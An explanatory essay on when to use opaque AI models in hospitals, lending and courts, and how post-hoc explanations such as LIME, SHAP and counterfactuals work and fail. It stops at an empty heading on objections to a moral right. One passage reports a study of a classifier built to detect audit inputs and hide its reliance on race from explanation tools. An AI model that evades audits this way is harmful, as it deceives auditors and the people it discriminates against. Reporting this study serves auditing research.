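# When to use an AI system that cannot be fully explained, and how to document and oversee it

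## What it means for an AI system to be hard to explain

Organisations use AI systems to predict whether a borrower will repay, whether a patient will get worse or whether a child is at risk. Many of these systems learn their rules from past cases, and some combine so many factors in so many ways that nobody, including their builders, can trace how a given input led to a given output, even with full access to the system. Such a system is an opaque model, or black box. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a points score, is simple or structured enough for a person to follow directly. Interpretable models sometimes perform worse than opaque ones, which makes it harder to choose between the two.

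Up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate during their stay, and staff use early warning scores to spot them in time. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS), developed by the Royal College of Physicians in London, gives points for readings such as breathing rate and blood pressure, and a nurse can add them up by hand. A newer tool, eCARTv5, feeds 97 variables into gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees that each correct errors left by the earlier ones. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 205,946 admissions to 21 American hospitals. It measured each score's AUROC, the probability that the score ranks a patient who is about to deteriorate above one who is not (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). eCARTv5 reached 0.828 and NEWS 0.767.

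On the ward, a difference of that kind affects how many deteriorating patients are identified. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, applied both scores to the records of 362,926 hospital stays in Connecticut's Yale New Haven system. At the high-risk alarm level, eCART flagged 12,711 of the 16,693 patients who went on to intensive care or died on the ward. NEWS flagged 11,238 of them, although it raised the alarm on 4,809 more patients overall than eCART did. Both papers list AgileMD, the company behind eCART, among their authors' affiliations. Both measure only prediction, and whether patients fare better depends on what clinicians do with the alarm. Churpek and colleagues concede that models of this type are "complex and difficult to interpret".

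A hospital that leans towards eCART must therefore decide whether it may use a model whose workings its staff cannot follow, what to record about that choice, and who will monitor the model in use and how.

### Explainability and interpretability

Official bodies give conflicting definitions of the two main terms in this discussion, explainability and interpretability. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, September 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) at the Bank for International Settlements, defines explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, such as why it recommended refusing a loan. It defines interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand how the model works internally. Under these definitions, an interpretable model is always explainable, because anyone who can follow its workings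 can also account for its output. But an explainable model is not always interpretable, since a bank may be able to give a fair account of what drove a refusal without being able to trace the calculation.

NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the voluntary risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in 2023, reverses these terms. It uses explainability for how a system reached a decision, and interpretability for why, including what the output means to the person using it. NIST is revising the framework, so its wording may change. American banking regulators, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, take explainability to mean how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which is close to what the FSI paper calls interpretability, while the OECD links the word to what affected people can understand. A supplier who promises an "explainable" model may therefore mean either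 of two different things, and a deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its own work) would benefit from asking which.

Under the FSI definitions, both properties are matters of degree. A supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept the answer "yes, to a certain extent". How explainable the model needs to be depends on its use and on who is asking.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

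*Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) treats opacity as a relation between a person and a system, so the same model can be opaque to the applicant it scores and clear to the bank that runs it. Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity can each prevent a person from understanding a system, and these causes are largely unrelated.

Secrecy is the easiest obstacle to remove, at least in principle. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sells a rival to NEWS called the Epic Deterioration Index. According to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, a validation study that used the index at Michigan Medicine, Epic had not publicly shared the details of the index's structure, parameters or training. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the index is complex, but publishing those details would settle the question. Secrecy is also no sign of greater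 accuracy. In the Yale New Haven records, Edelson and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.808 for Epic's index and 0.829 for NEWS, although they acknowledge two earlier studies in which the index appeared to perform better. Müller calls a related situation "shallow opacity": an institution could find out the reasons for a decision but tells the affected person only that the system has decided.

When people lack the expertise to understand an AI system, disclosing how it works only partly helps. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a tool that scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses the tool as an example of a "glass-box" system, one that learns its rules from data but leaves them open to inspection. The tool is a logistic regression, which multiplies each factor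 by a fixed weight, or coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. An auditor who has the coefficients can see which factors raise a score, but a parent without statistical training could learn very little from them. People without that expertise also need a plain-language explanation, training or an independent expert.

Disclosure does not remove opacity that comes from a model's complexity. If AgileMD published every tree in eCARTv5, outside researchers could run and test the model, which would be useful, but no reader could keep the combined effect of all those trees in mind. The same is true of deep neural networks, whose outputs depend on thousands or billions of adjustable numbers together. Müller calls this "standard" opacity and stresses that even after research, experts cannot understand such systems any more than laypeople can.

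The line between readable and unreadable models is less sharp than the labels suggest. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of intersecting rules written by hand, or a regression with thousands of variables, can also be too complex for a person to grasp. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an estimate that people can grasp at most about seven rules or nodes. By that estimate, a decision tree with forty branches is too complex to grasp, even though decision trees are usually called interpretable.

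These sources of opacity often occur together. A bank that buys a neural network from a vendor may find that the details are a trade secret, that too few of its staff could read the documentation, and that the model is too complex for any documentation to make it understandable. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the responding firms only partly understood the AI they used, because third parties supplied the models. Better contracts and better staff could reduce some of this opacity. The argument over opaque models is about the part that would remain, which is due to complexity.

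### How explanations after the fact work

When a model is too complex to follow, a separate method can produce a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output made afterwards. The three most widely used kinds are LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals. All three probe the model from outside by changing its inputs and observing its outputs. Critics dispute how faithful these explanations are, meaning how closely they match what the model computed.

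*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Suppose a classifier has labelled an online message as being about atheism. LIME explains that label as follows.

1. It describes the message in terms a person can read, here the presence or absence of each word.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with some words removed at random.
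3. It runs the original classifier on every copy and records the outputs.
4. It gives each copy a weight, exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the real message and σ sets how wide a neighbourhood counts. Near copies matter a great deal and distant ones hardly at all.
5. It fits a simple linear model to the weighted results, with a cap on the number of words. The coefficients of that small model are the explanation.

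Ribeiro and colleagues tested a classifier that distinguished messages about atheism from messages about Christianity with 94% accuracy on cases held back from training. Using LIME, they found that for one message it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a coincidence in the data that would not have held for messages outside the dataset, and the accuracy figure did not reveal this.

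LIME's small model approximates the original model only near a given case. A word that matters for one message may be irrelevant to another. If the original model's output curves sharply even near the case being explained, no straight-line approximation will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues point this out and suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) takes its arithmetic from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the factors in a prediction as the team. The method starts from a base value, the average prediction when it knows nothing about the case. It then reveals the factors one at a time and notes how far each moves the prediction. Because the size of each step can depend on what is already known, SHAP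 repeats this for every possible order and averages the steps. In symbols, the credit for factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of factors, S runs through every set of the other factors, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the factors in S are known.

With two factors, the sum is short enough to do by hand. Suppose a lender's model predicts the risk of default from income and debt. An applicant's predicted risk is 0.10 with neither factor known (the base value), 0.20 with income alone, 0.30 with debt alone, and 0.60 with both. If income comes first, it adds 0.10 and debt then adds 0.40. If debt comes first, it adds 0.20 and income then adds 0.30. Each factor's credit is the average of the two amounts it adds, which is (0.10 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.20 for income and (0.40 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.30 for debt. The base value and the two credits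 add up to the prediction, 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.60.

However, this explanation does not show that income and debt interact. On their own, they raise the risk by 0.10 and 0.20, which would bring it to 0.40. The other 0.20 comes only from this income and this debt occurring together, and SHAP splits it evenly between the two factors. A model in which the factors add up and never interact would get the same explanation.

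| | Lender's model | Model without interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither factor known | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Risk with income only | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Risk with debt only | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Risk with both | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SHAP credit for income | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| SHAP credit for debt | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A loan officer who sees only the last two rows cannot tell that leaving out the debt figure would lower the first model's prediction by 0.40 and the second's by 0.30. Plain SHAP values do not show interactions, but software can recover some of this information. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes Tree SHAP, a later extension for tree-based models, which estimates interactions separately.

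SHAP is appealing because of a theorem by Lundberg and Lee. Among explanations that give each factor a number and add the numbers up, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the numbers sum to the model's output, absent factors get zero, and a factor whose contribution grows never gets a smaller number. With 97 variables there are about 1.6 × 10²⁹ sets of factors, so practical versions approximate the Shapley values. One of them, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's regression with a different weighting that recovers the Shapley values. The approximations commonly assume that the factors are independent, but factors such as income and debt seldom are.

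A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different result. For a refused loan application, the method searches for altered versions that would have been approved and reports the one closest to the original. In an example from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) lists three uses for such explanations: understanding a decision, contesting it, and altering future ones. The lender need not reveal the model's internal workings, but it must decide what "closest" means, since a higher income and a smaller debt might each have been enough. It should also rule out changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

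### Who needs which explanation

Each of these methods suits some people better than others. A developer who wants to find faults can use a technical and even untidy explanation, provided it is faithful to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a data set in which the patient's identification number was strongly correlated with the outcome the model had to predict. An explanation that lists the number among the factors behind a prediction exposes this leak at once. The developer will also want to look at many cases as well as the model's general pattern.

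A reviewer, such as the nurse who receives an eCART alarm, has to assess one patient quickly. Churpek and colleagues ranked the variables by how much they matter to the model overall. The highest breathing rate of the past 24 hours came first, followed by the oxygen delivered to the patient and the lowest systolic blood pressure. This ranking helps a developer or an auditor judge whether the model relies on sensible variables, but it does not explain why the nurse's patient has a score of 97. Churpek and colleagues call for methods that would show clinicians what drives an individual patient's risk.

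Affected persons, the people a system helps make decisions about, usually want to know what counted against them and what they could do about it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual such as "your mortgage would have been approved if your average debt was 15% lower" may be more useful to a consumer than a technical account. But Müller observes that someone who asks "why?" after a refusal wants a justification as well as a cause. A correct statement that postcode contributed 0.15 to a risk score does not establish whether postcode should have counted. What the law requires an organisation to tell affected persons is a separate question.

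Regulators consider how a model behaves across all cases, not just one. FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, examined explainability more closely where firms had to justify decisions to clients, investors, auditors or FINMA itself. It looked at what drives an application and how the application behaves under different conditions. Insurance supervisors also expect auditors to receive fuller technical information than policyholders, according to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues.

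The explanation gap is the difference between the explanation a use requires and the one the system can give, and it has to be measured separately for each audience. Suppose a lender's neural network comes with a reliable counterfactual for every refusal. An applicant who wants to know how to qualify next year has the explanation she needs, so there is no gap. A supervisor who wants to know whether the model underprices risk across the whole loan book faces a wide gap, because a thousand separate counterfactuals do not explain the model as a whole. In Allegheny County, the gap is wider for the parent than for the auditor, who can read the coefficients. The parent still needs somebody to explain what they mean for one family.

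## Whether to refuse opaque models or judge them by their results

When a system cannot give the explanation a use calls for, an organisation can replace it with a model that people can read, or keep it and rely on evidence that it works. Researchers disagree about which to do when a mistake could deprive someone of their health, liberty or livelihood. Some would accept an opaque model for such decisions only if no interpretable model performs as well. Others think good evidence of reliability can justify using a model that nobody understands. Both groups doubt the popular compromise of keeping the opaque model and attaching a post-hoc explanation.

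### The logical case against post-hoc explanations

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), is the best-known case for refusing opaque models. Rudin starts by arguing that a small, readable model used only to explain a large opaque one must sometimes give different answers. If the two always agreed, the hospital or lender could use the small model directly and wouldn't need the large one. If they agree in 90% of cases, the small model misdescribes the large one in the other 10%, and the person reading an explanation usually can't tell which kind of case it is.

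Close agreement would not make the explanation faithful either, because two models can reach the same answers by different routes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race still counted after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin considers this inference a mistake. COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so a linear imitation fits it poorly, and since race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, the imitation may be using race to make up the difference. COMPAS itself may not use race at all. (It could still be unfair to Black defendants, since a score can disadvantage a group through other factors.)

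The argument applies to post-hoc explanations that imitate a model, but not all of them do. If a lender tells an applicant that $1,000 less debt would have secured the loan, anyone with access to the model can check this by changing the debt figure and running the model again. Exact SHAP values always add up to the model's prediction. But such explanations leave out a lot. Rudin illustrates this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a classifier's output. She compares two maps of the same photograph, one showing the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. They look essentially the same. A user who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing, although it doesn't show why the classifier labelled the image "husky" rather than "flute".

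### What people can find by reading a model

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation. Rudin gives an example built by CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. Using data from Broward County in Florida, it produced a list that predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and
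- anyone with more than three earlier offences.

The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defence lawyer can see that sex counts against the youngest men and object to that, and can check the number of earlier offences against the court file. The lawyer can also see that the model doesn't use the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS doesn't use it either, but as Rudin points out, many judges may not know that.

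A short model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If one entry in a hundred contains a typing error, and the errors are independent, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one. The rule list needs only three entries, so the chance is about 3%.

COMPAS is an awkward example, however, because its main problem is secrecy. Rudin notes that experts designed it by hand and that, judging by its documentation, people could understand it if the company published it. In another of her cases, during the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality readings from BreezoMeter, a company whose proprietary model rated dangerously polluted air as good. Because the model is secret, nobody outside the company can tell whether complexity caused the error. These cases support disclosure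 at least as much as they support simple models.

The case that best isolates complexity involves pneumonia patients. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which restates Rudin's argument, calls it the canonical example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network. Another consisted of readable rules, one of which predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

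Asthmatic patients with pneumonia died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that relied on a model's prediction of low risk to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept their death rate low. The researchers assumed that their neural network had learned this pattern too, where nobody could see it, so they chose a less accurate but readable model instead. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes this case and presents a new model for the problem. The model draws a separate curve for each factor and adds up the results, so a doctor who sees that asthma appears to protect patients can correct that term without changing the rest.

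Ordinary accuracy tests would not have exposed the fault. The asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care at the same hospitals as those in the training data, so a model that rated asthmatics as low-risk would have scored well. Someone who knew enough medicine to find the rule odd had to look at it.

A post-hoc explanation might have raised the same suspicion, as LIME did with the classifier that relied on the word "Posting". Rudin comes close to conceding this when she discusses a neural network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on some images and indicated the type of X-ray machine. She writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed this. The asthma case is therefore a strong argument for looking inside a model by some means. Whether the model must be interpretable depends on how far post-hoc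 explanations can be trusted.

### Unstable explanations and false ones

One reason to doubt post-hoc explanations is that they can change when nothing important has changed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), who found that small alterations to an input could produce a different explanation for the same prediction. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP explanations of credit decisions grew less stable as one of the two outcomes became rarer in the data. Defaults are rare in most loan books, so lenders are likely to meet this problem in ordinary business.

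Wrong explanations are also hard to detect. If LIME attributes a refusal mainly to debt and SHAP attributes it mainly to income, nobody can check them against what actually produced the refusal. Researchers can test both methods on simple models whose workings they know, but a method that does well on those may still fail on an opaque model.

Someone who controls a model can manipulate the explanations that LIME and Kernel SHAP produce. These tools rely on altered copies of real cases, many of which look unlike any real person, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Slack and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), built a deliberately racist classifier with a detector that separated real cases from altered copies. The classifier based its predictions on race for real people and on a harmless factor for the copies, so the explanations tended to name the harmless factor.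 An auditor who could inspect the whole program might find the detector, but one who could only run the explanation tool could easily miss it.

People willing to use opaque models accept much of this criticism. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, point out that when a second algorithm produces a heatmap or decision tree to explain the first, the doctor has no good reason to believe that it shows how the first algorithm works. The second algorithm is also opaque, so it has the same problem. Babic and Cohen (2024) agree that current explanation methods often cannot reveal the actual reasons for an automated decision. They conclude that explainability is a poor candidate for a moral or legal requirement, whereas Rudin concludes that organisations should use models that don't need such methods.

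LIME and SHAP compute their explanations from the original model's outputs, so *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes too far when it describes post hoc explanations as the work of a separate mechanism with "no formal connection to the original model". *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that these explanations are approximations but argues that they can still help clinicians to understand what a system does, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. This is plausible for a developer looking for faults, who loses little by following up a misleading lead, but less so for a nurse who has two minutes to make a decision about a patient.

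### Who has to prove that opacity is necessary

Rudin has a statistical argument for expecting that a readable model will often do the job as well as an opaque one, which the faults of explanations do not show by themselves. A limited set of past cases cannot single out one best model, and many models that use the factors differently will predict almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to read. Her 2024 paper with nine colleagues, *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, develops the idea for data in tables and for outcomes with a large element of chance, where the set should be especially large.

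This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it does not guarantee that one exists for a given task. Rudin says her theory may or may not hold, and she warns that a good simple model can be hard to find. The search may require heavy computation and experts in the field, and many organisations have no analysts with the right training. She thinks the effort is worthwhile because a flawed model for a high-stakes decision costs more than an analyst's time.

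She therefore wants to put the burden of proof on anyone who prefers an opaque model, and she suggests two rules. One would forbid organisations to deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The other would only require those who introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes a similar argument, objecting that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

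Even the stricter rule would permit an opaque model that performed slightly better than every readable one, and it sets no minimum for the difference. Under this rule, a hospital considering eCART would have to compare it with the best readable model that someone could build today from the same hospital records, rather than with NEWS, a points score designed for nurses to add up by hand. Rudin similarly criticizes studies that compare a recent neural network with a decision-tree method from 1984 and conclude that readable models are inaccurate.

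*No silver bullet* raises a different objection, arguing that "interpretable model" has no rigorous definition and that even the models Rudin favours need explaining. For example, suppose a lender approves anyone who has either a guarantor or enough savings, and its small decision tree checks for a guarantor first. An applicant with savings but no guarantor follows the path "no guarantor, enough savings, approve". Read literally, the path suggests that lacking a guarantor was part of the reason for approval, but it made no difference. Rudin reasonably accepts that interpretability means different things in different fields and comes in degrees, but a regulator who adopted her rule would still have to decide which models qualify.

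*Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) calls for medical models whose structure makes them interpretable, but acknowledges that it is still hard to make such models predict well from genetic data and medical images, where a single input may contain many thousands of values.

### Medicine without explanations

The best examples for the opposing view also come from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and its mechanism is still uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London argues from such cases that opaque models depart less from normal practice than critics suppose. Experienced doctors, too, often base their judgements on associations they cannot fully explain.

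London adds that treatments based on plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep breast cancer from returning, but a series of clinical trials showed that this was false. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to help prevent cancer. Researchers stopped one large trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took the supplements developed more cancer and died more often than those who did not. London concludes that when knowledge of causes is as patchy as it is in much of medicine, careful testing deserves more weight than a good explanation, and that a blanket preference for simpler models could lead to deaths.

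*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports the stronger view of Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if it is opaque. *Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a 2025 systematic review, still includes the comparison with aspirin among the arguments against expecting doctors to understand AI fully.

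London reads the asthma case differently from Rudin. The model was wrong only if it was meant to estimate how ill patients would be without treatment. As a prediction of who would die under normal hospital care, it was correct, and it might even have helped identify patients who needed more care. On this view, the mistake would have been to use the model for a decision that its data could not support. London would allow medical AI only for specific tasks on which researchers have tested it, just as regulators approve drugs for specific conditions.

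This is a fair diagnosis, but someone has to notice the mismatch in time. The developers of the pneumonia models knew they wanted to sort patients for admission, yet they learned that their data were unsuitable only because one model was readable. London's warning about readable models is harder to answer. A doctor may mistake a sensible-looking factor in a model for a cause and act on it, although the model records only correlations. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) favours interpretable models but concedes that even a fully transparent model does not provide causal understanding.

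Aspirin may be an imperfect comparison. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, observe that aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new information. People also decide how an algorithm works, while nature determines how aspirin does. A doctor in 1920 had no version of aspirin with a known mechanism to choose, but a hospital can sometimes choose a readable model and so may have to justify using an opaque one.

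### Computational reliabilism

London's case rests largely on medical history. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, offer a general theory of when people may believe a result they cannot check step by step. They wrote about computer simulations, which carry out far more steps than anyone could follow. They start from process reliabilism, a theory of knowledge associated with the philosopher Alvin Goldman, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but when a reliable machine makes a good cup, the next will probably be good too.

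In computational reliabilism, the simulation takes the place of the machine. If a person believes p because of a result from m, and m is a reliable simulation, then the belief in p is justified. Here p might be the claim that temperatures in the Arctic will rise. Goldman's theory does not require the believer to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek think scientists should have reasons for believing so, and they list four sources for them:

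- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis, in which researchers build several different models of the same thing and see whether they agree. Ajelli and colleagues did this for an epidemic in Italy, comparing a simulation of individual people with one that tracks whole populations.
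- The past successes and failures of the methods used.
- Expert knowledge, which is weak evidence by itself because experts have their own quirks.

The theory has an acknowledged gap. Each of these checks must be reliable, as must the methods that support it, but the theory does not establish where this chain ends. The theory is also harder to apply to machine learning than to simulations. A climate simulation starts from equations that scientists wrote down, so programmers can compare the code with them, but a model that learns its rules from past cases has no such equations behind it, so its users must rely more on validation.

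Durán and Jongsma make that argument for medicine. They imagine a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If it is reliable in the required sense, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right, even though nobody can trace the calculation, but that belief alone does not justify giving it. Durán and Jongsma illustrate this with an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would start antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups can accept the prediction and appeal to safety. The choice depends on how they weigh the risks, so Durán and Jongsma want doctors and patients to keep making it.

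Their argument answers Rudin less fully than it appears to, because by transparency they mean a second algorithm that explains the first, and a short rule list has no second algorithm. Their main objection to interpretable models themselves is that building them might "defeat the purpose of having AI altogether", which is a guess about how much performance would be lost. They also write that transparency is "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Véliz and colleagues point out that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that reliability does not require transparency.

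In a later version of the theory, Durán (*Beyond transparency*, 2025) treats accuracy as only part of reliability. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It reached an AUROC of 0.954. To check that it was not just memorising the pictures, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. The network was a success by ordinary technical standards, but Durán argues that nobody was justified in believing its outputs, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions and the network had no connection to any accepted knowledge about them.

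Durán therefore requires three kinds of evidence: technical performance, a sound basis in the relevant science, and acceptance by experts who have debated the method and tried to reproduce its results. This protects the theory from an obvious objection, but it also brings Durán's position closer to Rudin's, because judging whether a model has a sound scientific basis requires knowing at least roughly what it responds to. Durán acknowledges in a footnote that a supporter of post-hoc explanation could claim to supply this knowledge by showing that the network ignored everything scientifically relevant in the photographs. The theory also doesn't say how to weigh the kinds of evidence when they conflict, so it would give little help to a hospital whose model has excellent accuracy figures but whose specialists are sceptical.

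A reliable model can also become unreliable. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. It has correctly learned that people in one postal district face a higher risk because of a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may keep overstating the danger for patients who live there. Some will have unnecessary operations, and because they recover, nobody will recognise the mistake. Someone who could read the model might notice that it uses the postal district and ask why.

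### Whether interpretability is a goal in itself

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan questions whether there is a distinct black box problem to solve. Part of her objection, according to a summary by Pedeferri (2021), is that the key terms are vague. People who ask for an understandable model may want to understand its prediction, its inner workings or the justification for its output, and explaining one does not explain the others. Tracing a signal through a neural network is like answering "why did you say that?" by describing one's neurons firing.

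Krishnan also argues that people want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as fairness or reliability, and may be able to get that by other means. A lender that wants to avoid discrimination can compare how often its model wrongly refuses men and women without reading the model. This works well for faults that somebody has thought of, but reading a model is one of the few ways to find a fault that nobody has anticipated. The pneumonia researchers had no reason to test specifically for asthma until they saw the rule. Krishnan does not recommend abandoning the concept of interpretability.

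### The charge of a double standard

London and Krishnan both compare AI with human judgement, and Zerilli and colleagues (2019) built a separate argument on that comparison. Durán and Jongsma summarise it as a challenge to the assumptions that AI should be more transparent than people and that human decisions can be effectively inspected. A judge who refuses bail can give reasons, but nobody can examine the judge's brain to confirm that those reasons produced the decision, and people often construct their reasons afterwards. According to this argument, if society accepts this from judges and doctors, it has no good reason to demand a full account of a model's inner workings.

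Günther and Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022) that a double standard is sometimes right. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, and automated transport is one of their applications. Several differences between people and models support a similar conclusion. A fault in a widely sold model recurs wherever the model is used, while a judge's peculiarities affect one courtroom. People also share enough background to guess where a colleague is likely to go wrong, but a neural network that relies on the word "portable" on an X-ray makes mistakes no radiologist would expect. A colleague can also answer a follow-up question and reconsider.

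As London notes, an organisation can run an algorithm on thousands of past cases and measure its errors, which it can hardly do with a doctor. This advantage is a reason to demand more testing of models than of people and perhaps, if the tests are good, less explanation. The comparison with human judgement is therefore less decisive than either side hopes. It shows that requiring complete transparency is unreasonable, but few of Rudin's supporters ask for that where a short list of rules would do.

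In a 2025 review of the arguments in medicine, Blackman finds the case against opaque systems that act on their own compelling, but not the case against every medical system that lacks explainability.

### The facts in dispute

The disagreement would shrink considerably if people knew how much accuracy they lose by using the best interpretable model for a given task. Rudin reports that she has never encountered a high-stakes problem that required a fully opaque model, despite working on many in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. London, as well as Durán and Jongsma, write as though the loss could be serious. Preferring interpretable models endangers hardly anyone if the loss is usually close to zero, and Rudin's own proposed rule would allow the opaque model if the loss is large.

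They also disagree about whether testing can find the faults that people find by reading a model. Reliabilists need tests that would expose another error like the asthma rule, and that would detect when an old pattern no longer holds because a factory has closed. Rudin's side needs evidence that people who read a model notice such faults rather than approve whatever looks familiar.

The choice also depends on how people behave when they work with each kind of model. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer the charge that preferring interpretability is a "lethal prejudice" by arguing that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate opaque one. Greater accuracy does not help patients if doctors ignore the system. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, likewise treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it harms joint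 decisions by clinicians and machines, or hides a model's failure to work in new places. But doctors may also trust a system too much, and Véliz and colleagues leave open whether opaque algorithms make this more likely. Explanations do not reliably correct this overtrust. According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a 2026 review, they can raise, lower or not change clinicians' trust, depending on how the system presents them and how clinicians interpret them.

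## What people affected by a decision are owed

A lender whose model is right about 95% of applicants is still wrong about 50 in every 1,000. An applicant who was wrongly rejected needs to know what the lender held against her to show that it made a mistake. An applicant who was correctly rejected also needs that information if she wants to qualify next year. Some philosophers argue that these needs give people a right to an explanation even when a model is highly accurate, and European law now grants such a right in several forms.

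### Informed self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2021) bases this right on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. She begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which the authorities arrest Josef K. and execute him a year later without ever telling him the charge. He cannot avoid punishment by obeying rules he doesn't know, or appeal without knowing what he has to disprove. Her real-world example is IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate teachers and help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why.

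In Vredenburgh's account of self-advocacy, people should be able to influence the rules, plan their lives to meet them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. The last two abilities depend on each other, since it makes little sense to spend three years earning a qualification if a clerical error could cancel its value and nobody would correct it.

Vredenburgh argues that an interest grounds a right only if the interest is weighty, widespread and under threat, the proposed protection works better than the alternatives, and nobody could reasonably reject the burden it imposes. She limits the right to an explanation to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. These include private firms as well as the state, if they provide goods, such as jobs, that people need for a decent life.

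Under Vredenburgh's right to explanation, decision-makers owe people a causal and a normative account of their rules. For a refused loan, the causal part might be that the lender turns down people whose debts exceed 40% of their income, and the normative part would be its reason for drawing the line there. Vredenburgh would also have experts explain, free of charge, how a system treats the population as a whole. Her right would therefore exclude a model whose owner could not say, even roughly, which factors matter and why they should, but it would not exclude every opaque model.

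### Objections to a moral right

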